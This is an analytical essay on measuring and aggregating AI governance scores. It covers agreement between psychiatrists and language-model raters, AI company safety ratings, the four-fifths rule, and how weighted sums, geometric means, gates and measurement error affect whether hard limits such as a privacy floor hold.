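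For example, two assessors rate the same three AI systems. One scores them 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 3, 4 and 5. They agree on the order, but the second is two points more generous. The variance between the systems is 1 and the variance between the assessors is 2, so the ICC is 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.33. Another version of the ICC ignores differences in generosity and would give 1. If a system needs a 3 to pass, the first assessor approves one system and the second approves all three, so the version that counts generosity is the relevant one for decisions with a threshold.

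Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 chatbot answers to invented messages from people with mental health problems. The answers came from four language models, and the psychiatrists didn't know which model had written each one. They first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing their differences, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of every level.

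By the benchmark the researchers used, an ICC below 0.40 is poor and one of 0.75 or more is excellent. Every factor had an ICC below 0.40. The last column below shows how many psychiatrists' ratings would have to be averaged to reach an ICC of 0.75, calculated with the standard formula for averaged ratings.

| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Psychiatrists needed for 0.75 |
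|---|---|---|---|
| Active listening (the best) | 0.295 | 0.556 | 8 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 14 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | 16 |
| Boundaries and disclaimers (the worst) | 0.087 | 0.223 | 32 |

The figures for boundaries mostly reflect a difference in standards. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, including 163 of the 170 that a colleague gave a 4. Neither had misread the instructions. In interviews afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist said an answer deserved a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that the chatbot was an AI and not a professional. The colleague was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and didn't pretend to be therapy.

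The interviews also showed broader differences in how the psychiatrists judged answers. One asked first whether an answer could hurt someone. Another worried that safe but cold answers would make a person close the chat and never try again. The third gave most weight to the user's culture and circumstances, which the chatbot couldn't know. One of them said there is no objective test for a good response.

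Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three psychiatrists disagreed most on suicide and self-harm. They measured disagreement by how far the ratings for each topic lay from the psychiatrists' average. Their detailed figures put reinforcing hallucinations slightly higher, at 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.566 for self-harm. Answers about attention deficit disorder had the least disagreement, at 0.461. The experts did differ more where a mistake could be fatal, but the topics with the most and least disagreement were only about 0.14 points apart on a five-point scale.

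These small distances also help explain the low ICCs. The psychiatrists' overall average ratings were all between 3.6 and 4.2, so many of the answers may have been of similar quality. When answers barely differ in quality, even modest disagreement between raters accounts for most of the variation in scores. The same three people might have produced higher ICCs on a sample that included a larger number of terrible answers. A different sample would not fix the disagreement on the boundaries factor, where the two psychiatrists' averages were 1.7 points apart.

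The paper's analysis of the two harm factors is hard to trust. The methods section describes 5 as the best mark on every factor, but in the results section, high marks on these two mean more harm. The strictest psychiatrist gave the highest marks on both, so that person thought the answers either the most dangerous or the safest, depending on which section is right.

The researchers doubt that longer training would help, because experts who talk until they agree may be conforming to the group rather than judging independently. But a scoring scheme is meant to produce some conformity. An authority could replace the boundaries factor with a yes-or-no question about whether the chatbot says it is an AI, and the psychiatrists would then almost always agree. The dispute would then be about which question to ask, and the assessors' agreement would be no evidence that whoever wrote the question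 had chosen the better standard.

### When several decisions are defensible

O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue in *Escaping the Agreement Trap* that agreement is the wrong thing to measure, because when the rules allow two decisions, an assessor who makes the less popular one hasn't made an error. They use content moderation at Reddit, where they work, as their example. They propose a Defensibility Index, the share of decisions that the written rules clearly or plausibly support, and an Ambiguity Index, the share of cases where the rules could also have supported the opposite decision.

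They applied both to more than 193,000 decisions that a language model had made about past posts, none of which took effect on the site. A second language model received each post, the rules and the decision, and had to cite a rule before judging whether the decision was defensible. In a sample of 26,902 decisions meant to represent normal traffic, the first model scored 45.7% on F1, a standard measure of how well its removals matched those of human moderators, and 92.3% on the Defensibility Index. In a second sample with more disputed posts, the figures were 54.3% and 87.3%. The rules arguably allowed about 80% of the posts that the model had left up but human moderators had removed.

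The gap of 33 to 47 points looks larger than it should because F1 leaves out the harmless posts that the model and the moderators both left alone, while the Defensibility Index includes every decision. In the disputed sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 of 19,899 posts, so they agreed on 66%. Defensibility is 21 points higher than this agreement rate, compared with 33 points higher than F1. The smaller gap is still sizeable and supports the main argument.

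The most useful result for people who write scoring rules is that a few extra sentences per rule can reduce ambiguity almost as much as a full text with examples and exceptions. O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions from r/AskReddit, a large Reddit community, against three versions of its rules. With only the headings, 18.2% of the decisions were ambiguous, compared with 8.8% when short descriptions were added and 7.4% with the full text.

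However, defensibility can't replace agreement for governance scores. If the rules plausibly support both approving and refusing the housing system, the outcome still depends on which official reviews it, and a score should prevent that. The index works better as a test of auditability, since it measures whether an outsider can derive a decision from the rules. It also suits hard limits, because only one decision is defensible when a limit is clearly breached.

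The measure also depends on how well the model judges. The researchers compared its ratings with those of 121 respondents on only 30 cases and found a correlation of 0.66. They also had the model judge 100 deliberately difficult cases 1,000 times each, with its randomness set low. In 44 of them the verdict was unstable, with the model answering "indefensible" between 10% and 90% of the time.

### Language models as assessors

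Using one language model for every case gives all applicants the same assessor, which avoids disagreement between assessors but makes the choice of model very important. In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, Zietsman (2026) had three models score 34 public files of instructions for AI coding agents. Each file could earn up to 5 points for features such as a definition of success and a limit on what the agent may do.

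| Scoring model | Average score | Files below 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.24 | 50% |
| OpenAI Codex (GPT-5.4) | 2.51 | 47% |
| Google Gemini | 3.68 | 15% |

An organisation that used 2.5 as its pass mark could cut its failure rate by more than two thirds by switching from Claude to Gemini, without anyone editing a file. If Gemini were more generous by a constant amount, a higher pass mark would correct for it. Zietsman did not calculate a kappa, so it is unclear how well the models agreed about individual files. The study is also weak because it has a single author, whose own file came first out of the 34, although the models were not told who had written it.

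Han's experiments on automated finance give a better measure of how consistently one model repeats its own verdicts. With randomness turned off, a small model on a local machine gave its usual verdict in all 320 runs over 32 invented cases. A commercial model on its provider's servers gave its usual verdict in 319 of 320 runs, with the same setting and a fixed, dated version. A newer commercial model no longer accepts that setting, but still gave its usual verdict in 959 of 960 runs. In the one exception, it changed a clear loan approval into a referral to a human and gave a sensible reason. For most purposes, this is far better consistency than human assessors achieve.

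The design of the system around the model made much more difference. Han ran the small model both as a single agent and as a chain of ten agents that passed reports to one another. With randomness off, each arrangement repeated its own verdict every time, so an agency could truthfully call either one perfectly reproducible. But the two agreed in only 16 of the 32 cases.

Updating a model can also change its verdicts. Across four releases of one commercial model over 185 days, the first two gave the same usual verdict in all 32 cases, but the third and fourth each matched the first in only 29. Every change was towards caution, and the two later releases changed different cases.

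A model may reach the same verdict on each run through different reasoning, so Han measured agreement on the process separately from agreement on the outcome. Two runs counted as the same process only if the numbers and the recommended actions matched at every stage. A single agent met this standard in at most 8 of the 32 cases, and arrangements with several agents never did. Part of that drop is built into the measure, because longer chains have more stages that must match. The test also can't always distinguish a change of wording from a change of substance. Still, an auditor who reruns a scoring model and gets the same score can't assume that the model reached it for the same reasons.

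### Several ratings of the same companies

Outside raters also disagree because each one decides what to score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, so a company that scored well with one rater could easily get a middling score from another.

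They sorted the raters' hundreds of indicators into common categories and divided the disagreement into differences of weight, scope and measurement. Scope is what a rater includes, such as whether it counts lobbying. Measurement is which indicators a rater uses to assess the same thing, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. They also found that a rater who marked a company highly in one category tended to do so in others, which suggests that an overall impression influenced the separate grades.

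Designers of governance scores tend to argue most about weights, because weights are visible and obviously political. If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, more of that attention should go to how the indicators are defined.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators in six domains, from risk assessment to whistleblower protection. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, gathers evidence from public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts give each company a letter grade in the domains that match their expertise. The indicators within a domain have no fixed weights, so each reviewer decides which ones matter. The index averages the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averages the six domain grades.

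The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. A C could mean that every reviewer gave the company a C, or that half gave it an A and half an F. Outsiders also can't reproduce a domain grade from the evidence, because the reviewers don't write down how they weigh it. The institute acknowledges the tension between giving experts discretion and keeping the grades consistent.

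This makes small changes hard to interpret. OpenAI fell from a C+ in the previous edition to a C, scoring 2.28 when a C+ starts at 2.3. Between the two editions, the panel gained a member and the index gained two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Any of these changes, or a real decline, might account for the 0.02-point shortfall.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, took nearly the opposite approach and scored only one kind of document, the frameworks in which twelve companies set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. They used 65 criteria with published weights, and for each of the 780 resulting scores they published their reasons and the passage they relied on, so anyone can redo the arithmetic or dispute a particular score.

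Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The standard was deliberately ambitious, drawn from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One researcher first scored three of the four sections and another scored the fourth. Two more then reviewed everything, and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. Because the final scores are a consensus, they don't show how closely the four would have agreed if each had scored alone. The researchers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the framework of G42, which finished third. They disclose this, and readers can check G42's scores against the published reasons.

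Stelling and colleagues' scores also cover less than their precision suggests. They measure whether a framework contains a commitment and how fully the commitment is described, but not whether it is any good. A company could promise to act once its model reaches a certain level of danger, set that level far too high, and still score well on the criterion. It could also ignore the promise or rewrite it later.

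The two ratings appear to conflict on Meta and Google DeepMind. Meta is slightly ahead in the framework scores, by 21% to 20%, while Google DeepMind is well ahead overall in the AI Safety Index, by 2.01 to 1.32. Most of the difference is due to scope, because the index covers areas that the framework scores leave out, such as safety research, external testing and performance on safety benchmarks.

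The index's domain for safety frameworks is a fairer comparison, because the index's reviewers grade it using indicators that SaferAI developed. There, Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C−. Among the five companies with a framework that both ratings cover, both put Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last. They differ only on the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, which were one percentage point apart in the earlier scoring. Changing the weights could also reverse that order. The framework scores weight four sections equally, and on the rounded figures Google DeepMind would lead if the section on treating risks counted for two fifths of the total. Companies also revised their frameworks between the two assessments, so the reviewers were not always grading the same text.

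Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* introduced a third kind of rating on 1 December 2026. The company, which tests and compares AI models, sends them harmful requests and harmless ones on similar subjects. Its index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, so a model can't rank first by refusing everything. The index gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests.

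The index doesn't cover whistleblowing or commitments to pause development, and a careless company could in principle make a model that does very well on it. Its ranking could therefore differ from the other two without contradicting them. Artificial Analysis also left out bias, manipulation and other areas where the right response is a matter of judgment, and began with harms that almost everyone condemns. That should make the scoring more consistent, but partly because it excludes the kind of question on which the psychiatrists disagreed.

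Even within this narrow scope, how the index runs the models affects the comparison. It tests commercial models through their makers' own services, and runs downloadable models on local machines without separate safety filters. These are the conditions a determined attacker would face in each case. But a buyer who plans to put a filter in front of a downloadable model would be using a different system from the one the index scored.

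## What each way of combining scores does to a limit

Even if assessors agreed on every grade, the formula that combines the grades could still lead to approval of a system that a limit should stop. Some formulas protect a limit much better than others, but all of them require someone to first express a legal or moral norm as a number, which can lose part of the norm.

### Turning a norm into a number

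Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court held that the ban also covers requirements that look neutral but exclude one group more than another and have little to do with the job. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted guidelines with a numerical test for such requirements, the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, agencies generally regard a group's selection rate as evidence of "adverse impact" if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate (EEOC, 2024).

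Suppose an employer hires 50 of 100 male applicants and 39 of 100 female applicants. The women's rate is 78% of the men's, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule. But a process that treated men and women alike would produce a gap at least this large about 12% of the time. A bigger employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women. Its ratio is 82%, so it passes, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large. In *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006) ran simulations and found that the rule often signalled adverse impact when the groups had no underlying difference.

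Under the guidelines, a smaller gap may still count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant.

Failing the test also doesn't prove a breach of the law. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, sets out the steps of a court case. The person suing must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

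The rule is guidance, because the EEOC can issue binding rules under Title VII only on procedure, record-keeping and reporting, and its future is doubtful. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional, reasoning that a disparity matters only as evidence of likely intentional discrimination. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion doesn't have the force of law. But according to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its own interpretation, with a final rule projected for November 2026.

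Software developers have often used the 80% threshold without the rest of the rule. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, describe AI fairness tools that apply the threshold outside employment and outside the United States, sometimes to "remove" bias as well as to measure it. In 2023 the EEOC's chair warned against relying on the threshold alone and called the rule "a check" for the start of an investigation. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, argues that the legal question for any screening device is whether it measures what the job requires. A ratio of selection rates can't show this, since an employer who hired by lottery would usually pass the four-fifths rule if enough people applied.

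The ratio can also hide a disparity inside an average. Suppose 100 people in each of these groups apply:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White applicants** | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| **Black applicants** | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
| **Total** | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

Comparing either the races or the sexes gives a ratio of 100%, but the rate for Black women is 67% of the rate for Black men or white women. Kaye and Dixon report that researchers call this pattern "fairness gerrymandering".

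Stages of a hiring process can also offset one another. Under the guidelines, agencies usually don't examine each step if the process as a whole has no adverse impact. An AI screen might pass 60% of men and 40% of women, a ratio of 67%. If interviewers then choose 50% of the remaining men and 70% of the remaining women, the overall rates are 30% and 28%, and the process passes easily. A qualified woman whom the screen rejected is still excluded. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court rejected a balanced overall result as a defence, because Title VII protects individuals and not just groups.

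### Three systems under six rules

The same kind of offsetting happens when a city combines indicators. Suppose the city from the housing example compares three systems, scoring every indicator from 0 to 1. It keeps its weights and adds a privacy floor of 0.60, which System A falls below.

| System | Accuracy (weight 0.5) | Speed of review (weight 0.3) | Privacy (weight 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
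| B | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The city also raises its approval threshold to 0.70. The decision now depends on the rule for combining the indicators:

| Rule | A | B | C | Order | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.590 | A, B, C | A and B |
| Weighted geometric mean | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.586 | B, A, C | A and B |
| Minimum | 0.300 | 0.650 | 0.500 | B, C, A | None |
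| Privacy floor, then weighted sum | Out | 0.755 | 0.590 | B, C | B |
| Lexicographic order, privacy first | – | – | – | C, B, A | No threshold |
| Weighted sum, minus 0.25 for missing the floor | 0.555 | 0.755 | 0.590 | B, C, A | B |

Each system comes first under at least one rule, even though the grades and weights stay the same. The weighted sum ranks the system that breaks the limit first. The geometric mean ranks it second, but it is still approved.

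### How much weight a limit needs

A limit holds under a weighted sum only if missing it is enough to stop a system that is perfect in every other respect. Call the limit's indicator j and its weight w. If the weights add up to 1, a system with 0 on indicator j and 1 on everything else scores 1 − w. When the approval threshold is t, the system fails only if:

1 − w < t, which means w > 1 − t

With the city's threshold of 0.70, an indicator needs a weight above 0.30 for a score of zero on it to guarantee rejection. Privacy has a weight of 0.2, so the city would approve a system with no privacy protection if it scored perfectly on the other two indicators. A weighted sum with this threshold can enforce at most three such limits, because no more than three indicators can each have a weight above 0.30.

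A floor above zero needs more weight still. A system that falls just short of a floor c and is perfect elsewhere scores just under (1 − w) + wc. To stop every such system, the formula must satisfy:

1 − w(1 − c) ≤ t, which means w ≥ (1 − t) ÷ (1 − c)

For a threshold of 0.70, this gives:

| Floor | Weight needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.50, which is impossible |

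A weighted sum therefore can't enforce a floor higher than its threshold. It also can't enforce two floors of 0.6, because they would need a combined weight of 1.5.

Even where the weight is possible, it distorts the rest of the score. Suppose the city gives privacy a weight of 0.75 and divides the remaining 0.25 between accuracy and speed of review in their old proportions. System A now fails, as intended. But System B also fails, with 0.683, although it meets the privacy floor, and a system with perfect privacy and zeros for accuracy and speed of review passes with 0.75.

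A higher threshold reduces the weight a floor needs. At a threshold of 0.90, a floor of 0.6 needs a weight of only 0.25, but a system then has to be nearly perfect overall to win approval. The city could also assume that no real system is perfect. If the other indicators never went above 0.9, the weight needed at the original threshold would fall from 0.75 to 0.67. That is still very high, and the limit would stop working once a vendor built a product that scored above 0.9 on those indicators.

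The same arithmetic lets good values elsewhere offset a legal duty in the Santander procedure and a severe impact on people in Canada's questionnaire.

### Weights are exchange rates

If a city combines scores in a weighted sum and gives privacy a weight of 0.2 and accuracy 0.5, it will accept a loss of 0.10 on the privacy scale in return for a gain of 0.04 on the accuracy scale. The city might explain the weights by saying that accuracy is two and a half times as important, but what they actually set is the rate of exchange between the two scales.

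The size of that trade depends on the scales. With the same weights, if the accuracy scale in the original housing example started at 50% instead of 80%, one privacy grade would be worth five percentage points of accuracy instead of two. The city would therefore have to ask experts how much accuracy they would give up for one more privacy grade. Asking them to divide 100 points of "importance" among the indicators doesn't give the city that number, because a weight is meaningless without its scale. No finite weight can express a hard limit, because no gain in accuracy makes up for a breach.

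Garcia-Bernabeu and Hilario-Caballero (2021), in *Monitoring Multidimensional Phenomena with a Multicriteria Composite Performance Interval Approach*, add that linear formulas assume preferential independence, which means that the acceptable trade-off between two indicators doesn't depend on the level of a third. This assumption often fails. For example, the city may gladly accept slower appeals in exchange for accuracy if an official checks every decision before it takes effect, but may find the same trade-off unacceptable if the machine decides alone.

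The Glasgow Coma Scale, well known in medicine, has the same problem. Corrente, Greco and colleagues (2025) discuss it in *An Explainable and Interpretable Composite Indicator Based on Decision Rules*. The scale adds up points for a patient's eye, verbal and motor responses after a brain injury, and a total of 9 to 12 means a moderate injury. A patient who opens both eyes spontaneously (4) and obeys commands (6) but makes no sound (1) scores 11, as does one who opens both eyes spontaneously (4), speaks inappropriate words (3) and only withdraws from pain (4).

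Corrente and colleagues propose replacing or explaining such totals with if-then rules, which need no weights. One of their rules classifies a patient as severe whenever the motor response is no better than abnormal extension. A rule like this works as a gate, and anyone can read it. But they derived the rules from 21 invented patients whom the sum had already classified, and the rules can contradict each other on a new patient. For a fully oriented patient with that motor response, one rule gives "severe" and another gives "mild". Rules meant to protect a limit need to come from the people who set it, because rules learned from old scores may reproduce the compensation in those scores.

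### Formulas that penalise a weak point

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family of formulas. da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing*, describe the family with a single exponent, p. The formula gives the ordinary weighted average when p is 1 and the geometric mean when p is 0, and its result approaches the lowest indicator value as p becomes more negative. As p falls, a poor value on one indicator becomes harder to offset.

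To calculate the weighted geometric mean, the city raises each indicator to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. How much of one indicator is needed to offset a loss in another now depends on their levels. When System A's privacy is 0.30, losing another 0.01 of it takes about 0.013 of extra accuracy to offset, compared with 0.004 under the weighted sum. The accuracy needed rises as privacy falls, but it stays finite until privacy reaches zero, when the whole score becomes zero.

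The geometric mean therefore enforces a hard limit only at zero. If privacy had a weight of 0.2, a system with perfect scores on everything else would pass with a privacy score of 0.17. To enforce the floor of 0.60, privacy would need a weight of about 0.70 in the geometric mean, slightly less than the 0.75 it needs in the weighted sum.

Even the veto at zero depends on how scores are scaled. Many indices give 0 to the worst performer in the group and 1 to the best. Under that scaling, the bidder with the weakest privacy would get zero overall even if its privacy was excellent, and its score could rise if a bidder with even weaker privacy entered. da Silva Vieira and colleagues therefore recommend setting limits explicitly instead of letting the scaling determine them.

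Taking the minimum allows no compensation, since the weakest indicator determines the score. But it turns every indicator into a limit, with the approval threshold as the floor for all of them, so all three of the city's systems are refused. Improving any other indicator also leaves the score unchanged, so System B would still score 0.65 if its accuracy rose from 0.80 to 1. The city could use a different floor for each indicator by subtracting the floors first and requiring every difference to be at least zero, but it would then have a set of gates and no ranking.

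### Comparing systems in pairs

Other methods treat weights as measures of importance, which is what people usually intend. In 2009 work on ranking countries, Giuseppe Munda and Michela Nardo argued for comparing candidates in pairs, indicator by indicator. An indicator's weight is the number of votes it adds for whichever candidate does better on it, no matter by how much. Corrente and colleagues, citing Munda and Nardo, describe weights as trade-offs in compensatory methods and measures of relative importance in non-compensatory ones. The OECD handbook also includes pairwise methods.

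These methods are non-compensatory because a large lead on one indicator can't make up for losing on the others, but they don't guarantee that the winner meets a limit. System A beats both B and C on accuracy and speed of review, by 0.8 of the votes to 0.2, so it comes first despite having by far the worst privacy. It would still come first if its privacy fell to zero.

Some versions of a method called ELECTRE add a veto, so that one candidate can't outrank another if it is too much worse on any indicator. This would protect privacy when comparing A and B. But the veto depends on the difference between candidates, so it would not stop any of them if they all had a privacy value of 0.30.

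da Silva Vieira and colleagues ran 17 methods on invented data for ten countries and five indicators. For 13 of the 16 alternatives, the ranking was close to that of the plain average, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.99. This might suggest that the choice of method hardly matters. But the countries that moved most were the two with extreme profiles, which are the cases a limit is for. Country C had the worst value on both environmental indicators. The plain average ranked it eighth, the geometric mean put it in a tie for last, and the pairwise methods ranked it sixth.

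The methods that took their weights from the data were worse. One, principal component analysis, gives the most weight to the indicators that vary together most strongly. It gave the environmental indicators negative weights and ranked Country C first. Another lets each country use the weights that maximize its own score. Country I had the worst value on all three social indicators and still tied for first, because it could ignore them. A regulator who let vendors choose their weights this way would have no limits. The data were invented to illustrate the methods, so they aren't evidence of how often such cases occur in practice.

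### Strict priority and Debreu's result

A lexicographic order ranks systems the way a dictionary orders words. It compares them on privacy first, on accuracy only if privacy is exactly equal, and on speed of review only if both are equal, so privacy has absolute priority. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no formula can express such an order as a single number when the quantities are continuous.

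To prove this, suppose a formula gave every system a score, and better systems always scored higher. At each privacy level, a system with an accuracy of 1 would score higher than one with an accuracy of 0, leaving a gap between their scores. Any system with better privacy must score higher than both, so the gaps for different privacy levels never overlap. Every gap contains at least one fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers), so each privacy level could be given a fraction of its own. All the fractions can be listed one after another, so the privacy levels could be listed too. But privacy is measured on a continuous scale, and the points on such a scale can't be listed this way, so the formula can't exist.

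This result means that no formula, however complicated, can give one score priority at every level of a continuous scale. A formula can still enforce a floor by giving 0 to any system below it and the usual weighted sum to the rest, much as the Moral Check Index gives 0 to a system that breaches a critical safety limit.

Real procedures record finite steps, and then large weights can imitate a lexicographic order. Suppose the city grades privacy from 1 to 5 and gives whole points from 0 to 100 for accuracy and for speed of review. It could use:

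Score = 10,201 × privacy + 101 × accuracy + speed of review

The order is exactly lexicographic because one extra privacy grade adds 10,201 points, while perfect marks on both other indicators together add only 10,200.

The imitation works only if the smallest step in privacy outweighs everything below it. If the city halves the step, it has to double the weight, so the weight grows without limit as the steps get finer, in line with Debreu's result. The scores also get larger as indicators are added. With eight indicators on a scale from 0 to 100, the largest scores are too big for standard computer arithmetic to store exactly, which could damage even computational reproducibility.

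Under lexicographic order, a threshold also fails to enforce a minimum accuracy. If the city required at least a privacy grade of 3 with 70 points for accuracy, every system with a grade of 4 would pass, even with no accuracy. In the original comparison, the order likewise puts System C first because its privacy is 0.70 and System B's is 0.65. Both meet the privacy floor, so the limit doesn't justify accepting much lower accuracy and slower appeals for that small improvement.

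### Penalties and gates

Designers who want to keep a single score may prefer to subtract a penalty when a system misses a floor. If the city subtracted only 0.10, System A would score 0.705 and still pass. A system that barely missed the privacy floor and was perfect elsewhere would score almost 0.92 before the penalty, so the city needs to subtract at least 0.22 to be sure of refusing every system that misses.

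The city would need a larger penalty to rank the systems. The worst system that meets the floor, with zeros for accuracy and speed of review, scores 0.12. To rank it above every system that misses the floor, the city would have to subtract 0.80, the total weight of the other indicators, from the score of each one that misses it. The city would have to recalculate the penalty whenever it changed the weights.

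A penalty proportional to the shortfall can't enforce a floor, although it seems fairer. Whatever rate the city chooses, good marks elsewhere can make up for a small enough shortfall. Such a penalty may be the right rule for a soft goal.

A large enough fixed penalty gives the same approvals as a gate, but a gate is easier to audit. When System A scores 0.555 after a penalty, an outsider who sees only the total can't tell whether it broke a limit or was just mediocre. If the record shows a privacy value of 0.30 against a floor of 0.60, the outsider can see why the city refused the system and check the evidence for that one value.

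### What strict limits lose

Under a strict limit, a small shortfall on one indicator can outweigh large benefits to everyone. A hypothetical System D has perfect accuracy, perfect speed of review and a privacy value of 0.59. Its weighted sum is 0.918, far above System B's 0.755. The floor stops D and allows B, although B's privacy value is only 0.06 higher and its users would get more wrong decisions and slower appeals.

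A gate also discards information. It treats failing scores of 0.59 and 0.05 alike, although one system might need a minor repair and the other a complete redesign, and it treats passing scores of 0.61 and 1 alike. The case for letting a high score compensate for a low one is strongest when the indicators are substitutes. Two methods of detecting the same kind of error may well make up for each other's weaknesses, so requiring both to reach a floor could rule out a safe system.

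da Silva Vieira and colleagues also object to excluding a candidate that misses a threshold, because exclusion removes it from the comparison and may tempt some candidates to miss the threshold on purpose. They would give it the lowest score and keep it in the ranking. That makes sense for a league table of countries, where a government might prefer no rank to a bad one. A vendor that wants a licence has no such reason to fail, and keeping an unlawful system in the ranking risks giving it the contract when every other bidder drops out.

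The best reply to these objections is to use limits to decide which systems the city may use, and then a score to rank the ones that remain. Since every remaining system meets the limits, strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another without breaching them, and the city can trade accuracy against speed of review as it likes. System B wins under this procedure, and it still earns points for privacy above the floor. The city also has to accept that sometimes no system passes, in which case it keeps its human officials or asks for better bids.

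Most of the lost information can stay in the record. The refusal stands, but the city can tell System D's vendor that the system missed the limit by 0.01 and invite a new application once the vendor has fixed the problem.

The case of System D remains. If officials would approve D for its large benefits, they don't regard a privacy value of 0.60 as a hard limit, and they should either give privacy a larger weight or lower the floor to a level they would defend whatever the benefits. If a system below the floor breaks the law, officials have no authority to trade privacy for benefits, and D's high score is irrelevant. A gate therefore suits a short list of norms that the city is willing to enforce even when that means giving up large benefits.

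## Limits that are measured with error, add up or conflict

System D failed the city's gate because its privacy value was 0.59 and the floor was 0.60. That comparison assumed the city knew the value exactly. In practice the city would have one assessor's estimate, and another assessor might have put the same system at 0.62.

### Errors near the floor

Suppose the floor is 0.70 and assessors' estimates follow a bell curve around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two thirds fall within 0.05 of it. This error is small compared with the disagreement among the psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers.

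A system with a true value of 0.72 complies, but only by 0.4 standard deviations, so a single assessor passes it about 65.5% of the time. Two independent assessors disagree if one passes it and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways:

2 × 0.655 × 0.345 = 0.45

At a true value of 0.80, each assessor passes the system 97.7% of the time, and the chance that they disagree falls to about 4%. The assessors are equally careful in both cases, so how often they agree depends partly on how many systems lie close to the floor. A study that finds high agreement on clear cases therefore provides little evidence about borderline ones.

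More gates make this worse for compliant systems. If a system's true values are one standard deviation above each of five floors, it passes any one gate 84% of the time. When the errors are independent, it passes all five only 42% of the time (0.841^5). To have a 95% chance of passing all five, it would have to be about 2.3 standard deviations above every floor, which here means a true value of nearly 0.82. If the errors are positively correlated, for instance because one strict or generous person grades everything, the chance of passing all five is between 42% and 84%.

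The extra gates don't help catch a system that breaches only one limit. A system with a privacy value of 0.65 and excellent values elsewhere passes about 16% of the time, whether the city has one gate or five.

### Requiring the lower bound to clear the floor

One safeguard is Saparning's stricter test, which also requires the lower end of the confidence interval to reach the floor. If the city used a lower bound that the true value falls below only 5% of the time, it would subtract 1.645 times the standard error of 0.05, or about 0.082, from every estimate. A system would then need an estimate of 0.782 to pass.

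| True value | Complies? | Passes if the estimate reaches 0.70 | Passes if the lower bound reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | No | 16% | 0.4% |
| 0.69 | No | 42% | 3% |
| 0.72 | Yes | 66% | 11% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 84% | 26% |
| 0.80 | Yes | 98% | 64% |
| 0.85 | Yes | 99.9% | 91% |

The stricter test reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful refusals. A system that breaches the limit now has less than a 5% chance of approval, but the city refuses more than a third of systems with a true value of 0.80. For a system that faces five gates and has a true value of 0.80 on each, the stricter test lowers the chance of approval from 89% to 11%.

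That may be a good trade if the limit protects people's lives, but it is a worse one if refusal means keeping a slow manual process that makes more mistakes than the system would. The stricter test has the same effect as raising the floor to 0.782, so it shifts the disagreement between assessors to systems near that value without reducing it. Two assessors now disagree about 46% of the time on a system with a true value of 0.80.

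Better measurement reduces both kinds of error. If the city averages four independent assessments, the standard deviation halves to 0.025 and the estimate needed to pass falls to 0.741. A system with a true value of 0.80 on all five indicators then passes every gate about 95% of the time, while a system exactly at the floor still passes any given gate only 5% of the time. To save money, the city could order extra assessments only when the first estimate falls between 0.618 and 0.782, where one assessment isn't enough to decide.

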